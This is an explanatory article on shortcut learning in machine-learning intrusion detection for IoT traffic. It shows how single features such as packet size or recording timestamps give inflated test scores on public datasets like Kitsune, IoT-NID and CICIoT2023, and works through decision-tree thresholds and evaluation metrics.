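# Single-feature shortcuts in machine-learning intrusion detection for IoT traffic

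## How network traffic becomes training data and a test score

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or network and raises an alert when it finds what looks like an attack. Some of these systems compare traffic with known attack patterns written by hand. Others apply a decision rule that a machine-learning algorithm has derived from recorded examples. Researchers have built many machine-learning detectors for the Internet of Things (IoT), the everyday devices, such as cameras and thermostats, that exchange data over a network. Published detectors for IoT traffic often score 99 to 100%, but in several public datasets a single attribute of the traffic, such as packet size or recording time, is enough to reach such a score. When that attribute separates attack traffic from harmless ("benign") traffic for reasons that do not hold outside the dataset, it is a single-feature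 shortcut, and the score overstates how well the detector would work elsewhere.

High laboratory scores have not led to wide use of machine-learning intrusion detection. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 public datasets, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) point out that machine learning entered working security products much more slowly than it entered image or language processing. Turning network traffic into a published test score takes several steps (recording, labelling, feature extraction, training and testing), and most of them can introduce a shortcut.

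### Recording and labelling

An IoT network can carry traffic from many kinds of devices. The smart home in *ConCap* (2025) had some 40 to 50 on one router, including phones, laptops, games consoles, smart speakers, light bulbs and a television. A sensor may send a few dozen bytes and then stop, while a camera sends data continuously. The surveillance cameras in the real video network used to test the *Kitsune* detector (2018) each sent an average of 195 to 350 packets a second.

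Network data travels in packets. Each packet has a header that contains the sender's and receiver's addresses, port numbers that identify the program at each end, the protocol and a few control flags. The content, if there is any, is in the payload. A packet capture is a file in which a program such as Wireshark stores a copy of every packet that passes one point in the network, along with its arrival time.

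A capture from a live network comes without labels, so nobody can be sure which packets were hostile, and the network's owners rarely want to publish it. Most public datasets therefore come from a testbed, a laboratory network on which researchers attack their own devices. Martínez, Cambra and colleagues (2026), in *Labelled IoT flow-based network traffic dataset for cyberattack detection*, built theirs from Raspberry Pi single-board computers, a message broker, a web server and one attacking machine, all on a switch that copied the traffic to a monitoring computer. For each attack, they started a capture while benign traffic was running, launched the attack, recorded its start and end times, and saved the file. They then split the captures into connections and labelled a connection "attack" if it overlapped the recorded interval and had the attacker's fixed address at one end. For one attack,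 in which the attacker relays other machines' traffic, they used only the interval. This produced 3,617,388 labelled records, 741,907 of them attacks.

Other teams label more coarsely. The testbed for *CICIoT2023*, a widely used dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, had 105 devices. The team recorded 16 hours of benign traffic while no attack was running, then ran each attack as a separate experiment and labeled all the traffic captured in that experiment as that attack. In both datasets, the researchers based the labels on their notes of who attacked and when, without inspecting each packet.

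The attacks that matter here are these:

- In a SYN flood the attacker sends a server a mass of requests to open a connection and completes none of them.
- A UDP flood overwhelms the target with packets of UDP, a protocol that needs no opening exchange. An HTTP flood does the same with requests to a web server.
- Scanning means probing many addresses or ports and reading the replies, to learn which devices are running, what services they offer and sometimes which operating system they have.
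- In a brute-force attack the attacker tries passwords, usually from a prepared list, until one works.
- Mirai is malware that gets into IoT devices through factory-default passwords and then scans for further victims. Infected devices can flood a target together. For one of the *Kitsune* recordings the researchers infected a cheap security camera with a real sample.
- A man-in-the-middle attacker gets between two devices and relays, reads or alters their traffic. The usual method on a local network is ARP spoofing: forged messages that link another device's network address to the attacker's hardware.
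- Video injection is a man-in-the-middle attack on a camera, in which the attacker slips a recorded clip into the live stream.
- In covert DNS beaconing an infected machine stays in touch with its controller through periodic queries to DNS, the internet's directory of names.

### Three kinds of feature, one exchange

A learning algorithm needs each example as a row of values, called features. In the invented but ordinary exchange below, a thermostat sends one temperature reading to a hub over TCP, the protocol used for most connections that need reliable delivery.

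| Packet | Time (ms) | Direction | Flags | Size (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | thermostat to hub | SYN | 60 |
| 2 | 2 | hub to thermostat | SYN, ACK | 60 |
| 3 | 3 | thermostat to hub | ACK | 52 |
| 4 | 10 | thermostat to hub | ACK, with the reading | 152 |
| 5 | 12 | hub to thermostat | ACK | 52 |

With individual packet features, each row of this table becomes one example. Packet 4 becomes an example with size 152, time 10 ms, the ACK flag and its own addresses and ports, but nothing from packets 1 to 3.

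Flow features summarise the whole connection. A flow is the set of packets that share the same two addresses, the same two ports and the same protocol, so the exchange yields a single example with five packets, 376 bytes, a duration of 12 ms, a mean packet size of 75.2 bytes, and 264 bytes in one direction against 112 in the other. The software can compute these figures only once the flow is over. If no packet closes the connection, it waits for a timeout, which Martínez and colleagues set at 15 seconds without a packet. They also split any flow longer than 60 seconds, so an hour of video from one camera becomes many records.

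Window features summarise recent packets and are recalculated each time a packet arrives. *IoTGeM* (Kostas, Just and Lones, 2024), a method for building detectors that carry over to new networks, uses rolling windows of two, six and nine packets. With a window of two, the mean packet size in the thermostat's exchange goes from 60 bytes after packet 2 to 56, then 102, then 102 again. *IoTGeM* also uses expanding windows, which start small and keep all earlier packets as new ones arrive. Over an expanding window, the share of packets with a SYN flag starts at 100% and falls to 40% by packet 5.

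A window can also be a stretch of time. *Kitsune* computes 23 statistics over each of five stretches, from 100 milliseconds to one minute, which makes 115 features per packet. To avoid storing old packets, it gives an observation $t$ seconds old a weight of $2^{-\lambda t}$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the weight halves every second. The features in *CICIoT2023* are plain averages over blocks of 10 or 100 consecutive packets.

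### What one packet of a SYN flood gives away

The first three packets in the table are the three-way handshake that opens a TCP connection. The client sends a SYN, the server replies with a SYN-ACK, and the client confirms with an ACK. Eddy (2007) explains in *TCP SYN Flooding Attacks and Common Mitigations* how an attacker can exploit this handshake. When the server receives a SYN, it sets aside memory for the connection (more than 1,300 bytes in one Linux version of the time) and waits for the final ACK. It can hold only a limited number of these half-open connections per port, and typical default limits ranged from half a dozen to several dozen. The attacker reaches the limit by sending a burst of SYNs, often with forged sender addresses where no machine will answer. The server then rejects legitimate clients until the bogus connections time out, which is when the attacker sends the next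 burst. Defences have improved since, but the handshake remains in the current standard, Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* of 2022.

The thermostat's first packet can look the same as a packet from a flood against the same hub. Both have the SYN flag, both go to the same port, and both can be 60 bytes long. *Kitsune* notes that a lone SYN may be a benign attempt to connect or one of millions in an attack. A flow record of a flood connection has a SYN but no ACK from the client to complete the handshake. That is weak evidence by itself, since a thermostat that loses its Wi-Fi before sending the ACK leaves the same trace. Thousands of such openings to one port within a second are stronger evidence of a flood, but only a statistic that spans many connections can capture them.

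Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, use this example to argue that single packets are a poor basis for detection. They point out that what typically distinguishes a flood packet on its own is an address or some other value tied to that particular network. Eddy's memo illustrates how unreliable such a value is. The attack code that *Phrack* magazine published in 1996 put the same forged sender address on every packet, which made the flood fairly easy to filter, but a stronger attacker draws from a list of addresses.

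Quieter attacks can also be hard to detect from a single packet. During a man-in-the-middle attack, each packet of a camera's stream may be legitimate while the gaps between packets become less regular. DNS beacons are even harder to detect. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) found that each beacon in the Burgos data consists of standard DNS packets of 60 to 80 bytes with ordinary query times. Even a complete flow therefore looks like a normal lookup, and the attack lies in the repetition from one flow to the next.

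The one exception is an attack that consists of a single malformed packet, which makes the receiving device malfunction or crash because the device cannot process it. All the evidence is then in that packet. But a fixed rule in a firewall or packet filter can describe the malformation exactly, as Kostas and colleagues note, so a learning algorithm adds little.

### How a tree finds its threshold

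Many of the detectors in this literature are decision trees or collections of them. A tree is a sequence of comparisons, each between one feature and one threshold, and the training algorithm chooses both from labelled examples. For every feature it sorts the values, tries a cut between each pair of neighbours, and measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. One common measure is the Gini impurity,

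$$G = 1 - p_a^2 - p_b^2,$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the shares of attack and benign examples in a group. A pure group has $G = 0$; an even mixture of two classes has $G = 0.5$.

For example, a training set might contain six benign packets of 52, 52, 60, 60, 120 and 152 bytes and four 500-byte packets from a UDP flood. Together, the ten packets have an impurity of $1 - 0.4^2 - 0.6^2 = 0.48$. A cut at 90 bytes leaves four benign packets on one side and two benign and four attack packets on the other, for a weighted average impurity of about 0.27. A cut at 326 bytes, halfway between 152 and 500, separates all the benign packets from all the attack packets, for an average of zero. The algorithm chooses the cut at 326 and stops because both groups are pure.

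This tree is a one-rule classifier that makes no errors on these packets, using a single comparison on one feature. The calculation doesn't take into account why the flood packets have 500 bytes. If the attacker sets the tool to 100 bytes, the tree will miss every flood packet. It will also raise an alarm at any benign packet above 326 bytes. Deeper trees repeat the search inside each group, so two successive cuts on the same feature can isolate a narrow band of values, such as one exact packet size or, if the feature is a timestamp, one afternoon. A random forest averages many trees that each see a random part of the data, while boosting adds trees in sequence to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In both, the basic step is still a cut on one feature.

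Some detectors can be trained without labelled attacks. *Kitsune* trains small neural networks to reproduce the features of traffic that its operators assume to be benign, then raises an alert whenever the reproduction error exceeds a threshold. Developers still need recorded attacks to measure how well such a detector works.

### Training data, test data and the score

A model can do well on its training data by memorising it, so researchers keep some examples back as test data. For *CICIoT2023*, the team shuffled all the traffic together, trained on 80% and tested on the remaining 20%. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the examples into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeats this until each part has been the test once, and averages the scores. Both procedures usually assign examples at random. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) notes that neighbouring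 flows from one capture are near-duplicates, so random assignment puts near-copies of the training examples in the test data, which makes the test a weaker check on memorisation.

All the usual scores come from four counts. Suppose a test set has 1,000 flows, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Detector answers "attack" | Detector answers "benign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
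| Benign flows | 30 false positives (FP) | 870 true negatives (TN) | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN} = \frac{950}{1000} = 0.95$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall (or the true-positive rate) is the share of attacks that set off an alarm:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{80}{110} \approx 0.73 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80$$

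The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that set off an alarm:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} = \frac{30}{900} \approx 0.033$$

At a rate of 3%, more than a quarter of the alarms in this example are false, and that proportion rises as attacks become rarer.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{160}{210} \approx 0.76$$

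The benign class also has an F1, computed by treating "benign" as the class to detect; here it is 0.97. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted equally regardless of class size, so here it is $(0.76 + 0.97)/2 \approx 0.87$. Precision and recall can be macro-averaged the same way.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the answers agree with the labels beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement (the accuracy) and $p_e$ the agreement to expect from a detector that gives each answer as often as this one does (110 times "attack", 890 times "benign") but hands the answers out at random, then

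$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{110}{1000}\cdot\frac{100}{1000} + \frac{890}{1000}\cdot\frac{900}{1000} = 0.812,$$

which gives $\kappa = 0.138/0.188 \approx 0.73$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means none beyond chance.

Network data are rarely balanced, so accuracy can be high even when a model has learned nothing. A detector that labels every flow in the example benign has an accuracy of 0.90, but a recall of 0 and a kappa of 0. The same thing happened when Kostas and colleagues trained a tree to find video injection in the *Kitsune* data from packet size alone. Its accuracy was 0.959, but its kappa was 0.000 and its macro-averaged recall was exactly 0.5, the values that result when a model puts every packet into the larger class.

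Macro-F1 can also hide a missed attack type if all attacks count as one class. DNS beacons make up 1,611 of the 3.6 million flows that Martínez and colleagues published, about 0.04%, so a detector could miss all of them and barely change any overall score. Roy and Minu use macro-F1 as their main score for this dataset because plain accuracy would be misleading when 79% of the traffic is benign, but they also report recall for each attack.

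### When a predictive feature is a shortcut

A high test score, by whichever formula, shows that the model found something that separates the classes in data like its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions, such as real use. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network scores very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but does no better than guessing when the positions change, because it had learned location instead of shape. The paper also describes a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly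 badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

Shortcut learning differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on a random test set, which exposes the problem. A shortcut works on both, because randomly splitting one dataset leaves the same coincidences in the training and test sets. Geirhos and colleagues argue that telling a shortcut from the intended rule requires test data that differ systematically from the training data. More data of the same kind does not help much, because even very large datasets contain such regularities. Geirhos and colleagues draw their examples mostly from images and neural networks, but their definition covers any learning algorithm, and Roy and Minu have since applied it to IoT traffic and tree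 models.

When a feature of network traffic predicts attacks, it is useful to ask why it differs between attack and benign examples. SYN flood examples have a surplus of half-open connections because the attack works by filling the server's list with them, so an attacker can't avoid the surplus and still fill the list. The 500-byte packets in the small example differ because someone left a tool at a certain setting, which the attacker can change without weakening the attack. The hour of the recording is even less informative about the attack, since it reflects the laboratory's timetable.

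Many features fall between these extremes. A flood needs a high packet rate, so a high rate is real evidence of one, but a threshold that suits a network of quiet sensors may flag every camera on another network. Packet size can be a shortcut, but it can also be part of real evidence when combined with timing and direction over many packets. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the dataset and on the rule the model builds from that feature.

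## Packet size as the only feature

Researchers usually delete addresses from their data before training because an address identifies a machine. Packet size looks harmless by comparison. Kostas and colleagues tested how much packet size alone reveals in a June 2024 preprint, published in *IEEE Networking Letters* in 2025 as *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalization*.

Kostas and colleagues reasoned that a single packet holds little evidence of most attacks. Yet ten of the 68 studies from 2019 to 2023 in their literature review used individual packet features, and nine of those ten reported at least one score of 97% or higher. Some of these studies had probably left in values that identify a machine or a connection, such as port numbers. But Kostas and colleagues suspected that the scores were also high because attack traffic can be so uniform that even a basic measurement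 singles it out, and they tested this mainly with packet size.

### One feature, three recordings

Each decision tree was trained to separate attack packets from benign ones using a single feature. The packet-size tests used three recordings. Two came from the *Kitsune* data, one of video injection and one of Mirai. The third was a UDP flood from IoT-NID, a public dataset from 2019.

*IoT network intrusion dataset* describes IoT-NID, a set of 42 capture files of traffic from a smart speaker, a home camera, and some laptops and phones on a wireless network. Four of the files contain UDP floods mixed with benign traffic. Each records a separate session of the same attack, so a researcher can train on one and test on another. The *Kitsune* data have only one recording per attack. IoT-NID comes with filter rules instead of labels, and Kostas and colleagues used the rules to label each packet.

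The first kind of test used ten-fold cross-validation within one recording, repeated ten times, so each score is an average over 100 trees. The second kind used session 2 of the UDP flood for training and session 3 or session 4 for testing, again with 100 repetitions. These repetitions add little because only random choices inside the algorithm can change the result when the training and test data stay the same. For size, the standard deviation is 0.000, but this doesn't measure how much the score would vary over other sessions.

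### Why a flood has one size

A UDP packet consists of a payload and headers, which normally add 42 bytes on an Ethernet network (14 for Ethernet, 20 for IP and 8 for UDP). A simple flood tool sends packets in a loop, all with the payload length chosen in its settings. The tool may vary the source address, ports or content between packets, but this doesn't change their size. With a 500-byte payload, every packet in the flood is 542 bytes long.

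Benign packets vary more, because a temperature reading, a web page and a video frame contain different amounts of data. An invented recording of 1,000 packets might look like this:

| Packet size (bytes) | Benign packets | Flood packets |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 150 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 200 | 40 | 0 |
| 542 | 0 | 600 |
| 1,200 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,514 | 70 | 0 |

One threshold can't separate the classes here, since there are benign packets on both sides of the flood. Two can. With 400 benign and 600 flood packets, the Gini impurity starts at $1 - 0.4^2 - 0.6^2 = 0.48$. The best first cut is at 371 bytes, halfway between 200 and 542. It puts 280 benign packets in a pure group and leaves 120 benign and 600 flood packets in the other, which has an impurity of

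$$1 - \left(\tfrac{120}{720}\right)^2 - \left(\tfrac{600}{720}\right)^2 \approx 0.28.$$

The weighted average over both groups is 0.20. A second cut at 871 bytes, halfway between 542 and 1,200, splits the mixed group perfectly. The finished rule labels a packet an attack if its size is between 371 and 871 bytes, and it makes no errors.

The trees that Kostas and colleagues print for two other attacks also make two successive cuts on a single feature, but that feature is the destination port.

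The band between the two cuts is much wider than the flood's single packet size, and its edges depend on the sizes of the nearest benign packets. The rule would also catch a flood of 600-byte packets, but only by chance. On a busier network, benign packets would fill some of the gap and move the cuts closer to 542 bytes, so more training data could narrow the band and make the rule easier to evade. A later flood with 1,000-byte payloads would fall above the second cut and go undetected. Cross-validation within the first recording can't reveal this because every fold contains the same 542-byte packets.

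### The size results

The scores for size in the preprint are as follows. Precision, recall and F1 are macro-averages over the two classes.

| Recording | Test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoT-NID UDP flood, session 2 | cross-validation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| IoT-NID UDP flood | train on session 2, test on session 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
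| IoT-NID UDP flood | train on session 2, test on session 3 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| *Kitsune* Mirai | cross-validation | 0.899 | 0.804 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.688 |
| *Kitsune* video injection | cross-validation | 0.959 | 0.479 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.000 |

Within session 2, packet size alone is enough for an essentially perfect score. The kappa of 0.999 shows that the tree didn't simply put everything into a large majority class. The result doesn't depend on one training algorithm. In the first version of *IoTGeM*, from January 2024, Kostas and colleagues got an accuracy of 1.000 on the IoT-NID UDP flood from packet size with an ExtraTree, which picks its thresholds partly at random.

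The tree made almost no errors on session 4, even though no packet from that session was in the training data, so the rule is harder to dismiss as a product of random splitting. A test on a separate session is stricter than cross-validation, but a shortcut can still pass it when the attacker's settings stay the same.

### Reading an accuracy of 0.032

On session 3, the same rule gets about 3% of the packets right. This looks far worse than guessing, and the other scores in the row show why.

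As with the video injection scores described earlier, a macro-averaged recall of 0.500 and a kappa of zero mean that the tree put every packet into one class. Recall is then 1 for that class and 0 for the other. Precision for the chosen class equals its share of the packets. The other class never gets a prediction, so its precision is strictly undefined, and software usually counts it as zero. If the chosen class makes up 3.2% of the session, the scores are

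$$\text{accuracy} = 0.032, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{0.032 + 0}{2} = 0.016,$$

$$F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2 \times 0.032 \times 1}{0.032 + 1} \approx 0.031.$$

All three match the published figures. So the tree gave every packet the same label, and that label was right for 3.2% of them.

The scores alone don't show whether the tree called everything benign in a session that was almost all flood, or called everything an attack in a session that was almost all benign. A later table, in the 2025 revision of *IoTGeM*, favours the first reading. Kostas and colleagues list the contents of their test sets there, and the one from a separate UDP-flood session has 19,378 attack packets and 622 benign ones, or 3.1% benign. They don't give the session's number, so matching it to this session is an inference. The test set is presumably a sample, because it has exactly 20,000 packets, while IoT-NID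 has 949,284 UDP-flood packets in its four sessions. A random sample of that size from a session with 3.2% benign traffic would typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points, which could explain the difference.

A tree that has learned one narrow band of attack packet sizes labels everything outside that band benign. If the session 3 flood used packet sizes outside the band, the detector would have missed the whole flood and raised no false alarms.

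The abstract of the 2025 version reports that performance fell by more than 90% in tests across sessions. The fall in accuracy from 1.000 to 0.032 matches this, but its size depends heavily on the mix of benign and attack packets in session 3. If half the packets in the session had been benign, a tree that missed every attack would have had an accuracy of 0.5. Kappa is a better measure of the failure. It fell from 0.999 to 0.000, which means the rule went from near-perfect agreement with the labels to no agreement beyond chance.

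### The same failure with an accuracy of 0.959

On video injection the tree also put every packet into one class, but this time that class, benign, makes up 95.9% of the data. Its share is so high because the recording opens with a long stretch of benign traffic, and attack packets are mixed in only later.

In both cases, the tree very probably labelled everything benign and caught no attacks. It scored 0.959 on one recording because most of that traffic was benign, and 0.032 on the other because most of that traffic was flood.

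The two failures have different causes. A rule that had worked before failed on session 3, whereas the tree for video injection never found a useful rule, even though it trained and tested on the same recording. An injected clip has to pass for the camera's own stream, so its packets probably have similar sizes. The class imbalance makes detection even harder, because with 95.9% benign traffic, a size has to be about 23 times as common among attack packets as among benign ones before "attack" becomes its more likely label. Size might therefore carry some evidence of video injection that was too weak to change this tree's predictions.

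Mirai falls in between. Its accuracy of 0.899 is lower than video injection's, but its kappa is 0.688, so here the tree did learn something. The published scores imply that one class makes up about 84% of the packets, and that the tree correctly labelled about 89% of that class and 95% of the other. That would be a poor detector, but it is a lot to get from packet size alone. A likely reason is that Mirai's scanning produces many short, similar probes, which overlap in size with some of the short packets in ordinary traffic. Timestamps separate the classes in the same recording with an accuracy of 0.997, for reasons unrelated to the packets themselves.

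### Was the attack size really constant?

A fixed tree that uses only packet size has to give packets of the same size the same label. The tree trained on session 2 labelled the flood packets in sessions 2 and 4 as attacks and, on the reading above, those in session 3 as benign, so the session 3 packets must differ in size from the others. The size therefore cannot be constant across all four sessions, although Kostas and colleagues write in the preprint that the size of the attack packets "remains constant even across these different sessions".

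The paper's description of its packet-size histograms resolves most of the conflict. It says that session 1 resembles session 3 and session 2 resembles session 4, and it later calls sessions 2 and 3 "notably different". The attack size is therefore constant within each pair of sessions, and the sentence is wrong only if it covers all four. The paper also mentions that a tree trained on session 1 does very well on session 3, but gives no figure. The flood in session 3 is just as easy to detect from its packet size as the others, as long as the training data contain the right size.

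Kostas and colleagues deliberately compared similar and dissimilar sessions of the same attack, as they explain in the notes to their code. The two results therefore show what happens when the setting stays the same and when it changes. They don't show how often the setting changes in practice, and an average of 1.000 and 0.032 would be meaningless.

### HTTP floods in four datasets

The UDP tests all use IoT-NID, which one team recorded with the same equipment throughout. Kostas and colleagues plotted the packet sizes of HTTP floods from IoT-NID and three public IoT datasets from other laboratories: BoT-IoT, Edge-IIoTset and CIC-IoT-2022. They use the plot to show how uniform attack traffic is. In the 2025 revision of *IoTGeM*, they add that size patterns differ between datasets, so a model that relies on size in one will not succeed on another.

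The format of a web request makes this plausible. A request is text containing the page's path, the server's name and some details about the program that sent it. A tool that repeats one request against one server produces packets of one length. A longer server name makes the packets longer, and another tool may include different details. An HTTP flood also needs TCP connections, so the recording contains short handshake and acknowledgement packets. Those have similar sizes on most networks, but benign connections have them too.

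The plotted comparison gives a reason to expect failure, but it is weaker evidence than session 3, where the failure was measured. The preprint includes no test of a tree trained on HTTP-flood packet sizes from one dataset and applied to packets from another. Some sizes might overlap, and a broad enough size range could catch part of a flood from a different laboratory.

### Is a fixed size a legitimate signature?

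A security engineer could object that detecting a fixed packet size is reasonable, because attackers reuse tools and often leave the settings alone. Defenders have long written signatures, which are patterns that match a particular tool or piece of malware, and these are useful even though they miss other tools. The session 4 result supports this objection, since the flood came back with what appears to be the same setting and the rule from session 2 caught it.

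Kostas and colleagues answer that the size may change in another attack. The model will then miss the flood, or flag benign packets that happen to have the old size. Session 3 is an example of the first failure, and it was just another recording of the same type of attack by the same team, with no new tool or clever opponent. The rule had identified the tool's settings rather than the high volume of traffic that makes a UDP flood harmful.

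The second failure, false alarms, hardly shows up in these tests. IoT-NID has two smart devices and a few laptops and phones, so many packet sizes go unused and a flood can easily stand out. Another network may have a camera or a games console that sends packets in the learned band. If a camera sent 200 packets a second and only one in a thousand fell in that band, it would set off an alarm every five seconds on average. An engineer could deal with this by requiring many packets of that size within a second, but the rule would then need more than the size of a single packet.

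It is also unclear how good a signature of Mirai the packet size in the IoT-NID flood is. According to *IoT network intrusion dataset*, the dataset's makers generated the Mirai attack packets, including the UDP floods, on a laptop and then altered them to look as if they came from the IoT device. The packets' size reflects the settings of that laboratory run and may not match the size of the packets that infected cameras send.

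The objection holds for a detector built and described as a signature for one tool with one setting. The engineer would know what the rule covers and could write it as a single line in a packet filter, without training data. The objection fails for a model presented as a detector of UDP floods. To support that claim, researchers would have to test the model on floods with packet sizes absent from the training data, and the cross-validation within session 2 that gave 1.000 included no such floods.

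## Timestamps and the recording schedule

A rule based on a packet's date and time is useless for any traffic that arrives after the recording, because those timestamps never recur. Packet size can recur, since a flood can return with packets of the same size, as the one in session 4 did. A timestamp rule can still score almost perfectly on a public dataset, because researchers decide when each attack happens in a testbed.

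### How the schedule becomes the label

Roy and Minu checked the start times of the flows in the dataset from Martínez and colleagues. Martínez's team had recorded the dedicated benign traffic first. On the following days, it ran one type of attack after another: denial of service, man-in-the-middle, attacks on the messaging protocol MQTT, scanning, brute force, SQL injection (malicious database commands sent through a web form) and DNS beaconing. None of these periods overlap, so one can tell from the date alone which attack was running.

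This is a sensible way to run a laboratory, since one attack at a time is easier to control and to label. According to Goldschmidt and Chudá, labels commonly come from the time of the attack together with the addresses of attacker and victim, and this causes mislabelling. For ARP spoofing, Martínez and colleagues used the time alone. The label is then a function of the clock,

$$\text{label}(t) = \begin{cases}\text{attack} & \text{if } t_{\text{start}} \le t \le t_{\text{end}}\\ \text{benign} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

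and a model with access to timestamps can reconstruct it without using anything else about the traffic. It will reconstruct the mistakes too. If a harmless connection falls inside the interval and gets the label "attack", a model that follows the clock agrees with the wrong label and gets credit for it, while a model that correctly recognises the connection as harmless loses a point.

### The Kitsune recordings

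The nine recordings published with *Kitsune* also begin with benign traffic, because the detector learns from benign traffic alone. The researchers trained every algorithm in their comparison on the first million packets of a recording and tested it on the rest. (The Mirai recording has fewer than a million packets, so its training stretch must have been shorter.)

| Recording | What the attacker does | Packets | Training (min) | Test (min) |
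|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS scan | looks for devices and their operating systems | 1,697,851 | 33.3 | 18.9 |
| Fuzzing | sends random commands to the cameras' web servers | 2,244,139 | 33.3 | 52.2 |
| Video injection | slips a recorded clip into a live stream | 2,472,401 | 14.2 | 19.2 |
| ARP man-in-the-middle | intercepts local traffic with forged address messages | 2,504,267 | 8.05 | 20.1 |
| Active wiretap | intercepts traffic with a device spliced into a cable | 4,554,925 | 20.8 | 74.8 |
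| SSDP flood | makes cameras swamp the video recorder with announcements | 4,077,266 | 14.4 | 26.4 |
| SYN flood | overloads a camera's web server | 2,771,276 | 18.7 | 34.1 |
| SSL renegotiation | keeps asking a camera to redo its encryption set-up | 6,084,492 | 10.7 | 54.9 |
| Mirai | infects a device and scans for more victims | 764,137 | 52.0 | 66.9 |

Recording benign traffic first suits a detector of this kind, but the order becomes a shortcut when someone reuses the recordings to train a classifier on labelled packets from the whole file and keeps the timestamp as a feature.

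The first eight recordings come from the surveillance camera network. The Mirai recording lasts 119 minutes and comes from a Wi-Fi network with nine IoT devices and three PCs. The attack begins after 74 minutes, when the packet rate rises so sharply that the rate alone is almost enough to identify the attack. Benign activity appears to stop at the same moment, which is strange for a network of twelve machines and may mean that someone merged separate recordings into one file. When Kostas and colleagues plotted the labels against time, they found only benign packets before a certain point and attack packets after it.

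The video injection recording lasts about 33 minutes and is less cleanly divided, since benign packets continue among the attack packets. Kostas and colleagues examined the last 2,000 packets and found that attack and benign traffic alternated in a regular pattern.

### Time as the only feature

Kostas and colleagues repeated their packet-size experiments with time as the only feature, keeping everything else the same. They again report macro-averaged precision, recall and F1.

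| Recording | Test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kitsune* Mirai | cross-validation | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| *Kitsune* video injection | cross-validation | 0.988 | 0.933 | 0.919 | 0.926 | 0.852 |
| IoT-NID UDP flood, session 2 | cross-validation | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.671 |
| IoT-NID UDP flood | train on session 2, test on session 3 | 0.526 | 0.508 | 0.566 | 0.379 | 0.017 |
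| IoT-NID UDP flood | train on session 2, test on session 4 | 0.866 | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.861 | 0.722 |

Mirai is the simplest case. If every packet after minute 74 were an attack, one threshold would give a perfect score. The tree misclassifies 0.3% of packets, or about 2,300, and the published scores imply that nearly all of them belong to the smaller class, presumably the benign one. A little benign traffic probably continues after the attack starts.

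The video injection result is more surprising. The scores imply that the tree, using only timestamps, found about 84% of the attack packets and wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the benign ones, even though timestamps seem unlikely to separate a mixture of attack and benign packets. With packet size alone, the tree had done no better than chance on this attack (a kappa of 0.000).

The timing of the attacks is the likely reason. If the attack packets arrive in bursts, a tree can put one threshold at the start of each burst and another at the end. Cross-validation with random folds makes these thresholds easy to place. The recording has a packet every 0.8 milliseconds on average, and nine tenths of them are training data. A test packet therefore has both of its immediate neighbours in the training data 81% of the time, and at least one of them 99% of the time, so the tree can give it the label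 of the packets around it.

Time is least predictive on the UDP flood, where the tree's accuracy is 0.841. The scores imply that about 60% of the packets in that session belong to one class, so a tree that gave every packet that label would already get about 0.60. Time does much better than that, but falls far short of the perfect score that packet size gave in the same session.

Each of these tests used a single attack. When recordings of different attacks are combined, a model can also use the timestamp to tell which recording a packet came from. Vela and Pellicer (2026) discovered this by accident in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They trained a boosted-tree model on the *Kitsune* data using only port, IP address and timestamp, and got a macro-F1 of 0.984, which seemed too high for so few features. They then applied SHAP, a method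 that divides a model's output into contributions from each feature, and found that the timestamp contributed most. The model had learned to identify the recording, and each recording covered one attack. Without the timestamp, macro-F1 fell to 0.662.

Vela and Pellicer treat 0.662 as the model's true performance. That figure may be too high, since a port or an address can also reveal which recording the traffic came from. They also checked UNSW-NB15, a dataset of general rather than IoT network traffic, and report that its timestamps did not cause the same problem. Whether a time column creates a shortcut depends on how the recording schedule lines up with the labels.

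### Three attacks, six thresholds

Suppose a recording lasts 120 minutes, with the same number of flows in every minute. Three attacks run in minutes 30 to 40, 60 to 70 and 90 to 100. Every flow in those intervals is an attack and the rest are benign, so a quarter of the flows are attacks.

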